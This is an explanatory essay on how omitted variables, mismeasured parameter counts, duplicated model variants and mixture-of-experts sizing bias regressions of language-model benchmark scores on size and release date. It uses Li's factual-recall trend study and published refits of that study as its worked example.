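# Confounders in estimating AI capability trends from parameter count and release date

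## What the regression estimates and how a confounder biases it

A large language model is a neural network that produces text. Researchers usually describe its size by its parameter count, the number of learned weights. They measure what it can do with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks on which every model gets a score. For years, new models have tended to be larger than old ones and to score higher, so a rising average score doesn't show how much of the gain comes from building bigger models and how much from better data, architectures and training methods.

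Many studies try to separate the two with a linear regression:

score = b₀ + b₁ · log₁₀(parameters) + b₂ · date

Fitting the equation means choosing b₀, b₁ and b₂ to minimize the squared differences between its predictions and the scores of real models. The size coefficient b₁ is the expected difference in points between two models released on the same date, one with ten times as many parameters as the other. The time coefficient b₂ is the expected difference between two models of the same size released a month apart. The constant b₀ sets the overall level of the predictions. The equation uses the logarithm of parameter count because scores tend to rise by a similar amount each time size is multiplied by the same factor, so going from 1 to 10 billion parameters counts as the same step as going from 10 to 100 billion.

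Suppose b₁ is 15 and b₂ is 0.2. A model with 100 billion parameters should then beat a model with 10 billion from the same month by 15 points, and any model should beat one of equal size from a year earlier by 2.4 points. These values are invented, but the size coefficient is realistic. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) estimated 14.9 points per tenfold increase in size and 0.13 points per month for 100 models on a test of obscure facts.

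b₂ is attractive mainly because it appears to measure progress separately from growth in scale. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, estimated the same quantity in 2024 with data on 231 language models, using training compute (the number of arithmetic operations that training takes) as its measure of scale. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved roughly every 8 months, and that more compute and data accounted for 60 to 95 percent of the gains in performance. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) relates its own capability scale to training compute and release date, and estimates that capability at fixed compute rises by around 0.3 units a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. A fivefold range is fairly typical of the uncertainty in such estimates.

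The equation can also forecast the score of a model that does not exist yet from its size and release date. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits a variant for the 98th percentile of scores instead of the average, to estimate the best score that a model of, for example, 13 billion parameters could attain early and late in the period.

A fit of this kind can also be used to estimate a model's size from its score. The leading closed developers do not publish parameter counts, so Li fits score against log size on models of known size, then solves for the size that matches a closed model's score. The fit omits release date, which is harmless only if b₂ is close to zero. With the invented values above, a model a year newer than the typical calibration model would score 2.4 points higher at the same size, so the calculation would overstate its size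 by a factor of 10^(2.4/15), or about 1.45.

### What one row of the data contains

Each row of the data lists one model's score, parameter count and release date. A dense model has a single parameter count because it uses all its weights for every token (a word or piece of a word). Many recent models are mixtures of experts (MoE models), which contain many sub-networks, called experts, and pass each token through only a few of them. An MoE model has two parameter counts: total parameters, which are all the weights it stores, and active parameters, which are the smaller number it uses for any one token.

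Qwen4-35B-A3B is a current example. The Chinese company Alibaba released it in December 2026 as an open-weight model, meaning that anyone can download the weights. TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026) reports that it has 35 billion parameters and activates about 3 billion of them, the two numbers in its name. Developers can also switch off its reasoning mode (or thinking mode), in which the model writes intermediate reasoning before it answers, or set the reasoning effort to one of four levels. An evaluator who tests Qwen4 with reasoning on and again with reasoning off may well enter two rows, with different scores but the same size and date. The trained weights that such variants share are called their base weights.

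Yes-or-no properties enter the regression as indicator variables, equal to 1 if a model has the property and 0 if it does not. The coefficient on an indicator for reasoning mode is the average gap in points between reasoning and non-reasoning rows of the same size and date. Fixed effects are sets of indicators, such as one for each developer, that account for average differences between developers. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) includes developer effects alongside scale and progress shared by all firms.

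### The omitted-variable formula

A confounder is a variable related both to the predictor of interest, here the date, and to the score, and it biases the estimate if the researcher leaves it out. A few lines of algebra, which Cunningham sets out in lecture slides on regression, give the size of the bias. Let the complete, or "long", equation be

score = b₀ + b₂ · date + g · Z

where Z is some other property of the models and g its effect in points. Let Z itself drift over time:

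Z = p₀ + p · date + remainder

where the remainder has no correlation with date. Putting the expression for Z into the long equation gives

score = (b₀ + g · p₀) + (b₂ + g · p) · date + g · remainder

A researcher who fits the "short" equation, with date alone, therefore gets a slope of b₂ + g · p. In general:

short coefficient = long coefficient + effect of the omitted variable × its slope on the included one

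The short coefficient is the one the researcher gets by leaving Z out of the regression, and the long coefficient is the one they would get by including it. The effect of the omitted variable, g, is the difference in points associated with one more unit of Z among models released on the same date. The slope of Z on release date, p, is the number of units by which Z changes per month in the sample. This slope need not be causal and may only reflect which models the researcher collected.

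If Z is the base-10 logarithm of model size, g is the earlier figure of 15 points per tenfold increase in size. If models grow tenfold every 30 months, p is 1/30, and growth contributes 15 × 1/30 = 0.5 points a month. A regression on date alone then gives a slope of 0.7 points a month, although progress at fixed size is 0.2 points a month.

Including size in the regression removes this bias, but other confounders can still bias the estimate. The formula still holds, except that p is now the drift in Z among models of the same size (the date coefficient in a regression of Z on date and log size). Suppose reasoning mode adds 6 points on a test, and the share of rows in reasoning mode grows by 2 percentage points a month at any given size. Leaving out the reasoning-mode indicator then adds 6 × 0.02 = 0.12 to the time coefficient, making it 0.32 instead of 0.2.

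Good estimates of g and p are often unavailable, but their signs are easier to guess and are enough to determine the direction of the bias. The short coefficient is too high if g and p have the same sign and too low if their signs differ. Where reasoning mode raises scores and has become more common, a fit without the indicator overstates progress. Refusals lower scores on Li's test, which gives no credit when a model declines to answer, and later releases of Anthropic's Claude Opus models refuse far more often than earlier ones. The signs therefore differ, and a fit that leaves out refusals understates any progress.

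The sign of the bias from omitting a mixture-of-experts (MoE) indicator depends on how size is measured. An MoE model uses fewer weights per token than a dense model with the same total parameter count, so it might score lower. It stores more weights than a dense model with the same active parameter count, so it might score higher in that comparison. If MoE models make up a growing share of the sample, omitting the indicator would bias the time coefficient downward in a regression on total parameters and upward in a regression on active parameters.

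If either g or p is zero, there is no bias. A property that strongly affects scores but is equally common among old and new models of a given size only adds scatter. The biases from several omitted variables add together and can cancel, so a plausible coefficient is weak evidence that nothing is missing. Omitting a variable can bias the size coefficient in the same way. If models ten times larger are on average 10 months newer, a fit without the date gives 15 + 0.2 × 10 = 17 points per tenfold increase in size.

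Researchers should not control for every available variable, because some may be mediators. The predictor acts through a mediator, so controlling for it removes part of the effect the researcher wants to measure.

Collinearity, a strong correlation between predictors, makes their effects hard to tell apart. Size and date tend to rise together, so a regression needs large old models and small new ones to separate them. Where these are scarce, a few rows can change b₂ a lot. The estimate is still right on average if both variables are in an otherwise correct equation, but its standard error grows by a factor of 1/√(1 − r²), where r is the correlation between date and log size. This factor is 1.15 when r is 0.5 and 2.3 when r is 0.9. Epoch AI had this problem because compute and algorithms had improved over the same years, and its 95 percent interval for the halving time runs from 5 to 14 months.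 Dropping one of two collinear variables usually narrows the interval but brings back the omitted-variable bias.

### Problems that more controls do not solve

Omitted variables are one of four separate problems in this kind of data, along with mismeasured variables, rows that are not independent, and selected samples.

Qwen4-35B-A3B can be assigned several parameter counts. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, points out that the model stores another 20.5 billion parameters in a lookup table of learned vectors for short sequences of tokens. Qwen's page for the model on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, lists 57 billion, roughly the sum of the main network, the table and a 2-billion-parameter module for drafting several tokens at once. At 15 points per tenfold increase in size, the model's expected score is 3.2 points higher with a count of 57 billion than with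 35 billion, and 19 points higher than with the 3 billion active parameters. The best count may depend on the test. Kellogg cites an experiment in which the Chinese developer DeepSeek switched off a similar table in an earlier model, and scores fell by 56 to 71 percent on factual recall but by only 7 to 19 percent on reading comprehension.

Active parameter counts can be ambiguous too. *Introducing DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (DeepSeek, 2026) describes a 552-billion-parameter MoE model with 8 billion active parameters for input and 16 billion for output. According to the same announcement, from September 14, 2026, requests to the company's service for the older V4-Pro would go to V4.1-Flash until a new Pro model launched. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, according to the V4 model card (DeepSeek, 2026), so anyone who tested "V4-Pro" through that service in late September may have recorded a size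 almost three times too large. V4-Pro's release date is also uncertain, because DeepSeek released a preview in April 2026 and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813* describes a later official version that supersedes it. If the suffix is a date, the two versions are nearly four months apart.

Random errors in recorded size shrink b₁, and because newer models are larger on average, part of the size effect shifts into b₂. If error makes up a tenth of the variation in recorded log size among models of the same date, b₁ in the running example falls from 15 to 13.5. Growth in size contributes half a point a month, and a tenth of that shifts into b₂, raising it from 0.2 to 0.25. Errors that correlate with release date can cause more bias. If lookup tables become common and researchers leave them out of the parameter count, new models will seem smaller than they are, and any points gained from the tables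 will look like progress at fixed size.

Treating rows that share base weights as independent makes the estimated error in b₂ too small, though the repetition need not bias b₂ itself. For example, the DeepSeek model card lists three reasoning modes for V4, and DeepSeek also uses a separate name, DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Max, for the maximum-effort mode of V4-Pro. A leaderboard could therefore have three rows for V4-Pro's single set of weights. If every model in a sample appeared three times, and the unexplained parts of its three scores had a correlation of 0.8, the true variance of b₂ would be 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6 times the naive figure, and the standard error would be 1.6 times the naive figure.

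Successive releases may also share training, and version numbers don't reliably show whether they do. Li reasoned that separately trained models almost never invent the same wrong answer, and so compared the wrong answers that pairs of models gave to questions about rare facts. DeepSeek V3, V3.1 and V3.2 gave the same wrong answers often enough to suggest that the company had kept training a shared base.

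A sample is selected if a model's chance of entering it depends on its score, or on something related to the score. Li found developer-published results for only 30 open-weight models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and for 10 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Li's own test covered 93. The smallest models were missing from the published tables because they score near random. If small models enter a sample only once they clearly beat chance, the early small models in it will be unusually good for their time, so the trend will start too high and the estimate of b₂ will be too low. Developers would bias b₂ upward by publishing only the tests on which their newest model did well.

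## A trend fit worked through: factual recall in 100 open-weight models

Li fitted the size-and-date equation to test whether newer open-weight models recall obscure facts better than older models of the same size, and expected they would not. A model cannot work out the year a small museum opened from other facts it has learned, so it has to store the year in its weights, and the number of weights limits how many such facts it can store. Better training might enable a small model to reason as well as an older, larger one, but it would not increase the number of facts the small model can store.

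Experiments support such a limit. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained models on controlled datasets and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Storage fell to about 1 bit per parameter when each fact appeared 100 times in training instead of 1,000, according to their slides for *Physics of Language Models*. A developer whose models are below the limit could therefore improve recall without adding parameters, by training for longer or choosing text that repeats rare facts more often.

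The opposing prediction comes from *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), which uses standard benchmarks to estimate how fast models have grown in "capability density", roughly their ability per parameter. Li took the doubling time to be 3.5 months. If the same rate held for obscure facts, a new model would recall as many of them as a model twice its size released 3.5 months earlier.

### The test and the sample

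Li's test, the Incompressible Knowledge Probes (IKP), has 1,400 questions in seven tiers of 200. First-tier questions cover facts like the capital of Norway, and seventh-tier questions cover facts like which country Tadekho Hill is in (Canada). A language model wrote 401 questions, and 557 come from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's subfield and one paper, system, institution or co-author. Li wrote the remaining 97 or took them from earlier versions of the test.

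Six "landmark" models of increasing strength, from Qwen2.5-0.5B to Gemini 3.1 Pro, determine the tiers. A question belongs to a tier if that tier's landmark answers it correctly and the landmark below does not. The seventh tier holds questions that all six get wrong. Li discarded the roughly 15 percent of candidate questions that a weaker landmark got right and a stronger one got wrong. Landmarks do well in their own tiers by construction, so the results are worth checking without them.

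Another language model grades the answers. A correct answer earns one point, the right subfield without supporting evidence earns half a point, and a wrong answer or refusal earns nothing. The final score is the average of the seven tier scores, so each tier counts equally. Li's first version deducted a point for every wrong answer. The current version has no penalty and leaves out 89 questions that were ambiguous or had a wrong official answer.

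Without a penalty for wrong answers, guessing can't lower a model's score. SmolLM2-360M, with only 360 million parameters, scored 18 percent in the hardest tier, close to the 20 percent scored by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Li attributes part of the scores in that tier to lucky or partly informed guesses. Such guesses add noise mainly to the scores of the smallest models.

The trend regression covers 100 open-weight models from 23 developers. The earliest is Mistral 7B, from September 27, 2023, and the latest came out on June 12, 2026. Li measured the size of MoE models by total parameters, which predict recall better than active parameters do. Some rows are reasoning and non-reasoning variants of the same weights, so the sample contains fewer than 100 separately trained models.

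### Five specifications

Li fitted five versions of the equation. The table shows the coefficients in percentage points of IKP score. R² is the share of the variation in scores that a fit accounts for.

| Variables in the fit | Tenfold size | One month | Standard error (month) | Reasoning mode | MoE | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 14.94 | – | – | – | – | 0.8148 |
| Size, date | 14.45 | 0.131 | 0.099 | – | – | 0.8181 |
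| Size, date, reasoning | 14.21 | 0.075 | 0.103 | 2.77 | – | 0.8237 |
| Size, date, reasoning, MoE | 14.15 | 0.069 | 0.107 | 2.76 | 0.22 | 0.8237 |
| Date | – | 0.95 | 0.18 | – | – | 0.2180 |

Li published standard errors for the month coefficient in the three middle rows. The standard error of 0.18 in the last row follows from that fit's R² and the number of models. The same kind of calculation gives standard errors of about 0.7 for the size coefficient in the first row, 0.8 for the size coefficient in the second, and 1.6 for the reasoning coefficient in the third.

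Size alone accounts for 81 percent of the variation, and adding the date raises this by only a third of a percentage point. The 14.9 points per tenfold increase quoted earlier come from the fit on size alone, and including the date lowers the figure to about 14.5.

Two other projects support the finding that recall rises steadily with size, and one of them rules out release date as an explanation. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian-first models of 160 million to 6 billion parameters, all trained on the same 131 billion tokens. On a 1,000-question factual test, accuracy rose by 19.6 points per tenfold increase in size, and a linear fit to log size explained 97.5 percent of the variation.

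Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list scholarly references on 24 topics and checked the results against bibliographic databases. Reference accuracy rose by 22 to 24 points per tenfold increase in model size within the Mistral, Llama and Gemma families. It rose by 37 points within Qwen3, but the smallest Qwen3 model recalled almost nothing, which makes the slope look steeper.

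These slopes aren't directly comparable, because a slope depends on how hard the questions are. Within IKP, a tenfold increase in size adds 30 points in the fourth tier but only 2 in the seventh, where even large models fail. Li's size coefficient is in effect an average over the tiers, so it depends on the mix of easy and hard questions. The time coefficient does too, so their ratio is easier to compare across tests than either coefficient alone.

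### How much of the date-only slope is growth in size

A researcher who fitted score against date alone would find a gain of 0.95 points a month, or 11.4 points a year. With size in the equation the gain is 0.13 points a month. The omitted-variable formula links the two figures:

0.95 = 0.13 + 14.45 × p

so

p = 0.82 / 14.45 ≈ 0.057

Here p is the slope of log₁₀ size on date, so sizes in the sample grew by about 0.057 log₁₀ units a month. That is 0.68 a year, or a factor of nearly five (10^0.68). This growth accounts for 86 percent of the date-only slope.

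The nearly fivefold growth describes Li's sample and may not match the growth of open-weight models in general. Developers released small models throughout the period. If Li had included more of the recent small models, p would have been smaller and the date-only slope flatter, even with every model's score unchanged.

Leaving out the date raises the size coefficient from 14.45 to 14.94, so by the same formula, models ten times larger were on average 3.7 months newer (0.49 / 0.131). The product of the two slopes, 0.057 × 3.7 ≈ 0.21, is the square of the correlation between date and log size, so the correlation is about 0.46. Collinearity therefore raises the standard error of the time coefficient by only about 13 percent.

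### What the two indicators add

Adding the reasoning-mode indicator lowers the time coefficient by 0.056, from 0.131 to 0.075. The indicator's coefficient is 2.77 points, so by the same formula the share of reasoning rows among models of equal size must have risen by 2 percentage points a month (0.056 / 2.77 = 0.02). Adding the MoE indicator changes almost nothing once total size is in the equation.

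An F-test checks whether the two indicators together improve the fit by more than chance would. It compares the gain in R² per added variable with the unexplained variation per remaining degree of freedom (100 models minus 5 fitted coefficients):

F = [(0.8237 − 0.8181) / 2] / [(1 − 0.8237) / 95] ≈ 1.5

If neither property affected scores, an F at least this large would occur about 23 percent of the time (a p-value of about 0.23). Significance at the usual 5 percent level requires an F of about 3.1. The joint test slightly understates the evidence for a reasoning effect, because it averages the reasoning indicator's contribution with the MoE indicator's, which is nearly zero. Tested alone, the reasoning indicator has a p-value of about 0.08.

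A weak F-test is also a poor reason to leave a control out of a trend regression. The reasoning indicator adds less than 1 percentage point to R², but including it cuts the estimated time trend by more than two-fifths. The choice matters little here because the change, 0.056 points a month, is only about half a standard error.

### Converting a doubling time into a monthly coefficient

To test the Densing Law, Li had to express its doubling time in the units of the regression. Define a model's effective size as the number of parameters that a reference model would need to get the same score. Suppose that effective size doubles every D months among models with the same actual size. After t months, log₁₀ of effective size has risen by t × log₁₀(2) / D. Each unit of log₁₀ size is worth b₁ points, so the expected monthly gain is

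b₂ = b₁ × log₁₀(2) / D

With b₁ = 14.94 and D = 3.5, the benchmark is 14.94 × 0.301 / 3.5 ≈ 1.29 points a month, or 15.4 points a year. The size coefficient from the fit that includes the date would lower it to 1.24 points a month.

The estimate of 0.131 is 11.6 standard errors below the benchmark. The gap is still about 11 standard errors or more with one or both indicators added, and Li reports p-values below 10⁻¹⁵ for all three fits. The estimates are much closer to zero, with p-values of 0.19, 0.47 and 0.52 against no trend. Li writes in the commentary on the table that all three of these p-values exceed 0.3, but the first does not. The sentence may be left over from the first version, whose published estimate and interval imply a p-value of about 0.3.

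Li also computed a bootstrap interval, which does not rely on the usual formula for standard errors. Li drew 100 models at random from the sample, with repeats allowed, refitted the equation, and did this 4,000 times. The middle 95 percent of the time coefficients ran from −0.037 to 0.326 points a month, a range that includes zero and ends far below 1.29. The interval is probably too narrow, because drawing models one at a time still treats variants with the same weights as separate models.

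Li also tested whether the result depended on which models were included. Removing two models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model, barely changed the coefficient (0.135, p = 0.18). Removing the six models with fewer than a billion parameters raised it to 0.197 (p = 0.06). Some of the later models in this group did worse than earlier ones. For example, Qwen3.5-0.8B, from 2026, scored 14.1 percent, while the older and smaller SmolLM2-360M scored 28.4 percent. Both results still reject the Densing benchmark by a wide margin, but the second weakens the case for "no trend".

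The conversion can also be run backwards, to find the doubling time that a given coefficient implies:

D = b₁ × log₁₀(2) / b₂

In the fit with size and date, the estimate of 0.131 corresponds to effective size doubling every 33 months, and the upper end of the bootstrap interval to doubling every 13 months. Li's data therefore rule out a doubling time of 3.5 months for factual recall, but not one of 18 months.

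The date-only fit would have led to a very different conclusion. Its slope of 0.95 is about three-quarters of the Densing prediction of 1.29, although Li describes it as much smaller. Someone who read the slope as progress at fixed size would infer a doubling time of 4.7 months and might well take that as support for the Densing Law.

### Outside refits of the time coefficient

Li credits an AI coding agent with planning the work, running the experiments and writing the paper, which makes independent checks especially useful. In a post on the forum LessWrong, Benjamin Sturgeon and Lawrence Chan (2026) reran the first version's analysis using Li's published code and data. That version had 96 dated models and a time coefficient of −0.10 points a month, with an interval from −0.31 to 0.08. Its Densing benchmark was 1.17.

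They changed the specification and the sample in several ways:

- They added 22 indicators for developers, so that the time coefficient compares each developer's newer models with its own older ones. This removes the bias that would arise if developers who entered the sample late had unusually strong or weak models for their size.
- They added 33 indicators for model families, which narrows the comparison to releases within a family. A family whose models all came out on the same date then contributes nothing to the time coefficient.
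- They removed the reasoning variants, and in a separate fit they removed the open-weight landmarks.
- They repeated the analysis with and without a floor on the tier scores.

Sturgeon and Chan's main objection was that Li's code raised negative scores to zero, although the paper stated that it did not. A model that guesses freely can score below zero in the hard tiers because each wrong answer loses a point. When Sturgeon and Chan removed this floor, the typical score of models under a billion parameters fell from about 5 to −39, while that of models above 500 billion fell only from 57 to 51. The floor therefore had a large effect on the size coefficient and on the sizes Li had estimated for closed models.

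It affected the conclusion about time much less. Every refit put the time coefficient within 0.4 points a month of zero and rejected the benchmark of 1.17. Removing the floor also stretches the scale, so a Densing benchmark recalculated from the steeper size coefficient would be higher than 1.17 and even further from the estimates.

A band of 0.4 points either side of zero is still fairly wide. On the floored scale, where a tenfold increase in size adds about 15 points, a gain of 0.4 points a month would be equivalent to doubling effective size every 11 months. The refits also predate the no-penalty scoring, so they don't show how developer or family effects would change the current estimate of 0.131.

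The estimate moved from −0.10 to 0.13 between the two versions, when Li changed the penalty, the questions and the sample. This change of 0.23 is more than twice the standard error of either estimate. The standard error reflects which models are in the sample but not the researcher's choice of scoring rule, so the published interval understates the uncertainty about a small trend.

### What a flat average trend means

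Sturgeon and Chan accept the result but think Li overstates it by calling the Densing Law "falsified". On their reading, open-weight models of a given size have improved on tests such as MMLU and HumanEval, a programming test, but not at recalling rare facts. The Densing Law was meant to describe general capability, and they argue that its proponents did not intend it to cover fact storage. Li's regression shows that the law cannot be applied to every kind of test, but not that it fails on the benchmarks it was based on.

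Models of the same size can still differ in how much they know, even when the average is flat. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with 284 billion parameters, scored 74.8 percent, 6 points more than the older DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 39.2 percent, down from 43.8 for Llama 3 8B, its predecessor of the same size. Li concludes that small recent models know no more than older ones of the same size. This is roughly true on average, but the DeepSeek pair shows that a developer can raise the score substantially while cutting the number of parameters.

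The cause of the flat trend is less certain than the trend itself. Models may have a fixed storage limit, or they may have become better at storing facts while other changes, such as more frequent refusals or different training text, offset the gain. Smith and colleagues found that recall improved by about 8 points for every tenfold increase in the number of scholarly works on a topic, their proxy for how often the topic appears in training data. If developers devoted a larger share of training to code and mathematics and a smaller share to text about obscure people and places, recall at a fixed size could stay flat even as models became better at storing facts from their training data.

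To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need models of the same size with known training data. The *Neurograf* experiment comes close, though it holds the data fixed and varies the size. Its smaller models gained quickly at first but did not catch up with the larger ones after further training on the same stream. A storage limit would produce this result, although the experiment covers only one model family and no models larger than 6 billion parameters.

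## Which parameter count to use for mixture-of-experts models

Li's flat time trend depends on measuring the size of MoE models by total parameters. In a robustness check, Li used active parameters instead, and the time coefficient rose from 0.13 to 0.84 points a month on a 100-point scale. At the higher rate, effective size would double about every 5 months instead of every 33. The scores did not change, so the difference comes from whether the parameter count includes the experts that a token skips.

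### How routing separates storage from computation

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. A typical layer has an attention part, which combines information from different tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. An MoE model replaces the single feed-forward network in some or all layers with a set of experts, each a feed-forward network of its own. A small component called the router then handles each token in three steps:

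1. It computes a score for every expert from the token's current vector.
2. It selects the k experts with the highest scores, often between 2 and 16 of them.
3. The selected experts process the token, and the layer adds their outputs together, weighted by the router's scores.

The next token may use different experts, so the model has to store all of them. Doubling the number of experts without changing k therefore nearly doubles the stored weights in those layers but adds almost no computation per token.

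Training cost follows the active count as well. Each active weight takes about two arithmetic operations per token when the model makes a prediction and about four more when training adjusts the weights, so

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Parameters vs FLOPs*, compared this approximation with a detailed count of operations and found that the two nearly matched at every level of sparsity they studied. By this formula, training a dense model with 100 billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²³ operations. An MoE model with 100 billion total and 10 billion active parameters takes a tenth of that, the same as a dense model with 10 billion parameters. Its developer could therefore train it on ten times as many tokens with the same compute as the large dense model.

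Sparsity usually means the share of experts that a token skips, which is 1 − k/E when each token uses k of a layer's E experts. It can't be converted directly into a ratio of total to active parameters, because every token also uses the attention weights and other shared parts. *How Sparse Probability Maps Shape Mixture-of-Experts Routing* (2026) describes a small model that uses 2 of 26 experts in each MoE layer. Each of these layers has 13 times as many experts as a token uses, but the model's total of 297 million parameters is only 2.75 times its active count of 108 million. About 82 million of the active parameters are in the tables that convert tokens to vectors and back. Half of these are used only to look up input vectors and need almost no arithmetic, which is one reason equal active counts don't guarantee equal computation. In models with hundreds of billions of parameters, such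 tables are a much smaller share of the total.

Because of this mechanism, different abilities may depend on different parameter counts. If one expert stores the year a museum opened, the router only has to send the right tokens to that expert, and other experts can store other facts. Capacity for facts should therefore grow with total parameters. Working through a calculation depends more on how much processing each token gets, and therefore on active parameters. This reasoning depends on the router finding the right expert and on every expert having been trained on enough data, and neither is certain.

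### A false trend from four models

Suppose that a test measures only recall, and that every model's score is exactly

score = 20 + 15 × log₁₀(total parameters in billions)

The equation has no date term, so capability at a fixed size does not improve over time. Suppose also that developers switch from dense to MoE models between 2024 and 2026.

| Model | Release | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Score |
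|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | January 2024 | 10 | 10 | 35 |
| Dense | January 2024 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| MoE | January 2026 | 100 | 10 | 50 |
| MoE | January 2026 | 1,000 | 100 | 65 |

A researcher who uses active parameters will find a gain of 15 points in 24 months between the two models with 10 billion, and the same gain between the two with 100 billion. The regression therefore gives a time coefficient of 0.625 points a month, which would mean that effective size doubles every 7.2 months. A regression on total parameters gives a time coefficient of zero.

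The false trend is omitted-variable bias. Log total size is the sum of log active size and log(total/active), and the regression on active parameters omits the second term. Each one-unit increase in that term adds 15 points, and the term rises by one unit in 24 months, so the bias is 15 × 1/24 = 0.625 points per month.

Conversely, using total parameters could hide real progress on a test where scores depend on active parameters. On such a test, the two models from 2026 would score 35 and 50, and a regression on total parameters would show a decline of 0.625 points a month.

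Both regressions fit the four scores in the table perfectly, so we cannot use R² to choose between them. All the old models are dense and all the new ones have a total-to-active ratio of ten, so we cannot separate the effect of the ratio from the effect of time with these data. A dense model with 10 billion parameters from January 2026 would distinguish the two effects. It would score 35 if total size explains everything, and 50 if models with the same active size had really improved.

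### Total and active parameters in Li's data

Among the 41 MoE models in Li's calibration sample, total parameters explain 67 percent of the variation in scores (an R² of 0.67) and active parameters explain 41 percent. The slopes are almost identical, at 14.5 points per tenfold increase in total parameters and 14.4 points per tenfold increase in active parameters.

Comparing MoE with dense models gives stronger evidence. Li's separate regression lines predict a score of about 40 percent for a dense model with 10 billion parameters and about 60 percent for an MoE model with 10 billion active parameters. A dense model would need more than 200 billion parameters to reach 60 percent. At equal total size, MoE models lead by only 2 to 4 points.

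These lines pool models from different developers and years. Some developers have released a dense and an MoE model of similar total size in the same generation, and comparing the two removes most of those differences. The table below uses Li's scores for three such pairs. The last two columns show the score gap that each parameter count would predict if scores rose 15 points per tenfold increase in parameters.

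| MoE model | Dense model | Observed gap (MoE minus dense) | Predicted from total | Predicted from active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Gemma 4 31B | −1.8 | −1.1 | −13.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-32B | −1.8 | −0.4 | −15.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Qwen3.5-27B | +3.0 | +1.7 | −14.3 |

Total parameters predict all three gaps to within 1.5 points, while active parameters miss each by more than 11 points. The Qwen3 MoE model's small deficit may be an artifact, because Qwen3-32B is one of the test's landmark models and nearly all of its lead comes from its own tier. Three pairs are a small sample, but they avoid the weakness of the four-model example because the dense and MoE models in each pair belong to the same generation.

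Li therefore has good grounds for calling the trend of 0.84 points a month an artifact of using active parameters. The jump of 0.71 points a month also gives a rough estimate of how quickly the sample became sparser. If a tenfold increase in total parameters corresponds to 14.45 points, then log₁₀(total/active) rose by about 0.049 a month among models with the same active count, so the ratio nearly quadrupled each year. Much of this increase presumably comes from the switch from dense to MoE models, since a dense model has a ratio of one.

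The architecture label also needs checking. Li's results table lists OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as dense, but *Beyond Benchmarks* (Ying, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies it as an MoE model. The error doesn't affect a regression that uses only total size and date. It would matter in a regression with an MoE indicator, and in one on active parameters if the researcher entered all 120 billion as active.

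### Testing both counts in one regression

A researcher can let the data choose between the two counts by fitting

score = b₀ + b₁ · log(active) + b₂ · log(total/active) + b₃ · date

This regression is a nested test because it includes the simpler regressions on total or active parameters as special cases. The coefficient b₁ is the gain from multiplying both active and total size by ten, which keeps their ratio the same. The coefficient b₂ is the gain from multiplying total size by ten while active size stays the same.

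- If b₂ = b₁, the two size terms add up to b₁ · log(total), and total parameters are sufficient.
- If b₂ = 0, the ratio has no effect, and active parameters are sufficient.
- If b₂ = b₁/2, the two terms add up to b₁ · log√(total × active). The right measure of size is then the geometric mean of the two counts.

The fraction b₂/b₁ is the estimated weight on total parameters. With b₁ set to 15, the three pairs in the table give 0.95 for Gemma 4, 0.91 for Qwen3 and 1.08 for Qwen3.5. Total parameter count therefore seems close to sufficient for factual recall.

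The test is easier to run with log(active) and log(total) as the two size variables. The fit is identical, but the coefficient on log(active) becomes b₁ − b₂ and the coefficient on log(total) becomes b₂. An ordinary t-test on the first coefficient tests whether total parameters are sufficient, and a t-test on the second tests whether active parameters are. A large p-value may only mean that the sample is unable to distinguish the effects of the two counts, so the confidence interval for b₂ is more informative than either test.

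The regression needs models of similar age with different total-to-active ratios. In the four-model example, it has no unique solution because the ratio and the date change together. The researcher could attribute all 15 points to sparsity, all 15 to time, or any mixture of the two.

#### The geometric-mean rule

The geometric mean of total and active parameters is a common rule of thumb for the dense equivalent of an MoE model. It gives √(235 × 22) ≈ 72 billion for Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion total and 22 billion active parameters. *Confidence-Adaptive SwiGLU for Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) uses a similar rule, which counts shared weights in full and multiplies the expert weights by √(k/E), where each token uses k of E experts. The two rules would give the same answer if all weights were in experts. For a model with 10 billion shared weights and 90 billion in experts, of which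 each token uses one-sixteenth, the geometric mean gives about 40 billion and the other rule gives 32.5 billion. The paper bases its rule on the intuition that capacity grows more slowly than the number of expert weights, and does not estimate the exponent.

The geometric mean looks wrong for factual recall. It predicts that the MoE models in the three pairs will score 6 to 8 points below the dense ones, and they don't.

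The rule works better for training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, but only for some models. *The qs Inequality* (2026) calculates how large a dense model must be to match an MoE model's loss. One MoE model in the paper has 1.3 billion active parameters and a loss of 2.12, while a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters has a loss of 2.34. Assuming loss is proportional to size to the power −0.076, the dense model would have to be (2.34/2.12)^(1/0.076) ≈ 3.7 times as large to match the MoE model. For an MoE model with 350 million active parameters, the multiplier is 5.3.

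The geometric-mean rule multiplies a model's active parameter count by √(total/active). This multiplier can't exceed √(E/k), where E is the number of experts and k is the number used per token. For Google's GLaM, which uses 2 of 64 experts, the limit is 5.7, and the paper puts the actual multiplier at 4 to 6. For Switch-C, which uses 1 of 2,048, the limit is 45, but the paper's figure is about 3, so one fixed exponent evidently can't describe both models.

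### What controlled experiments found

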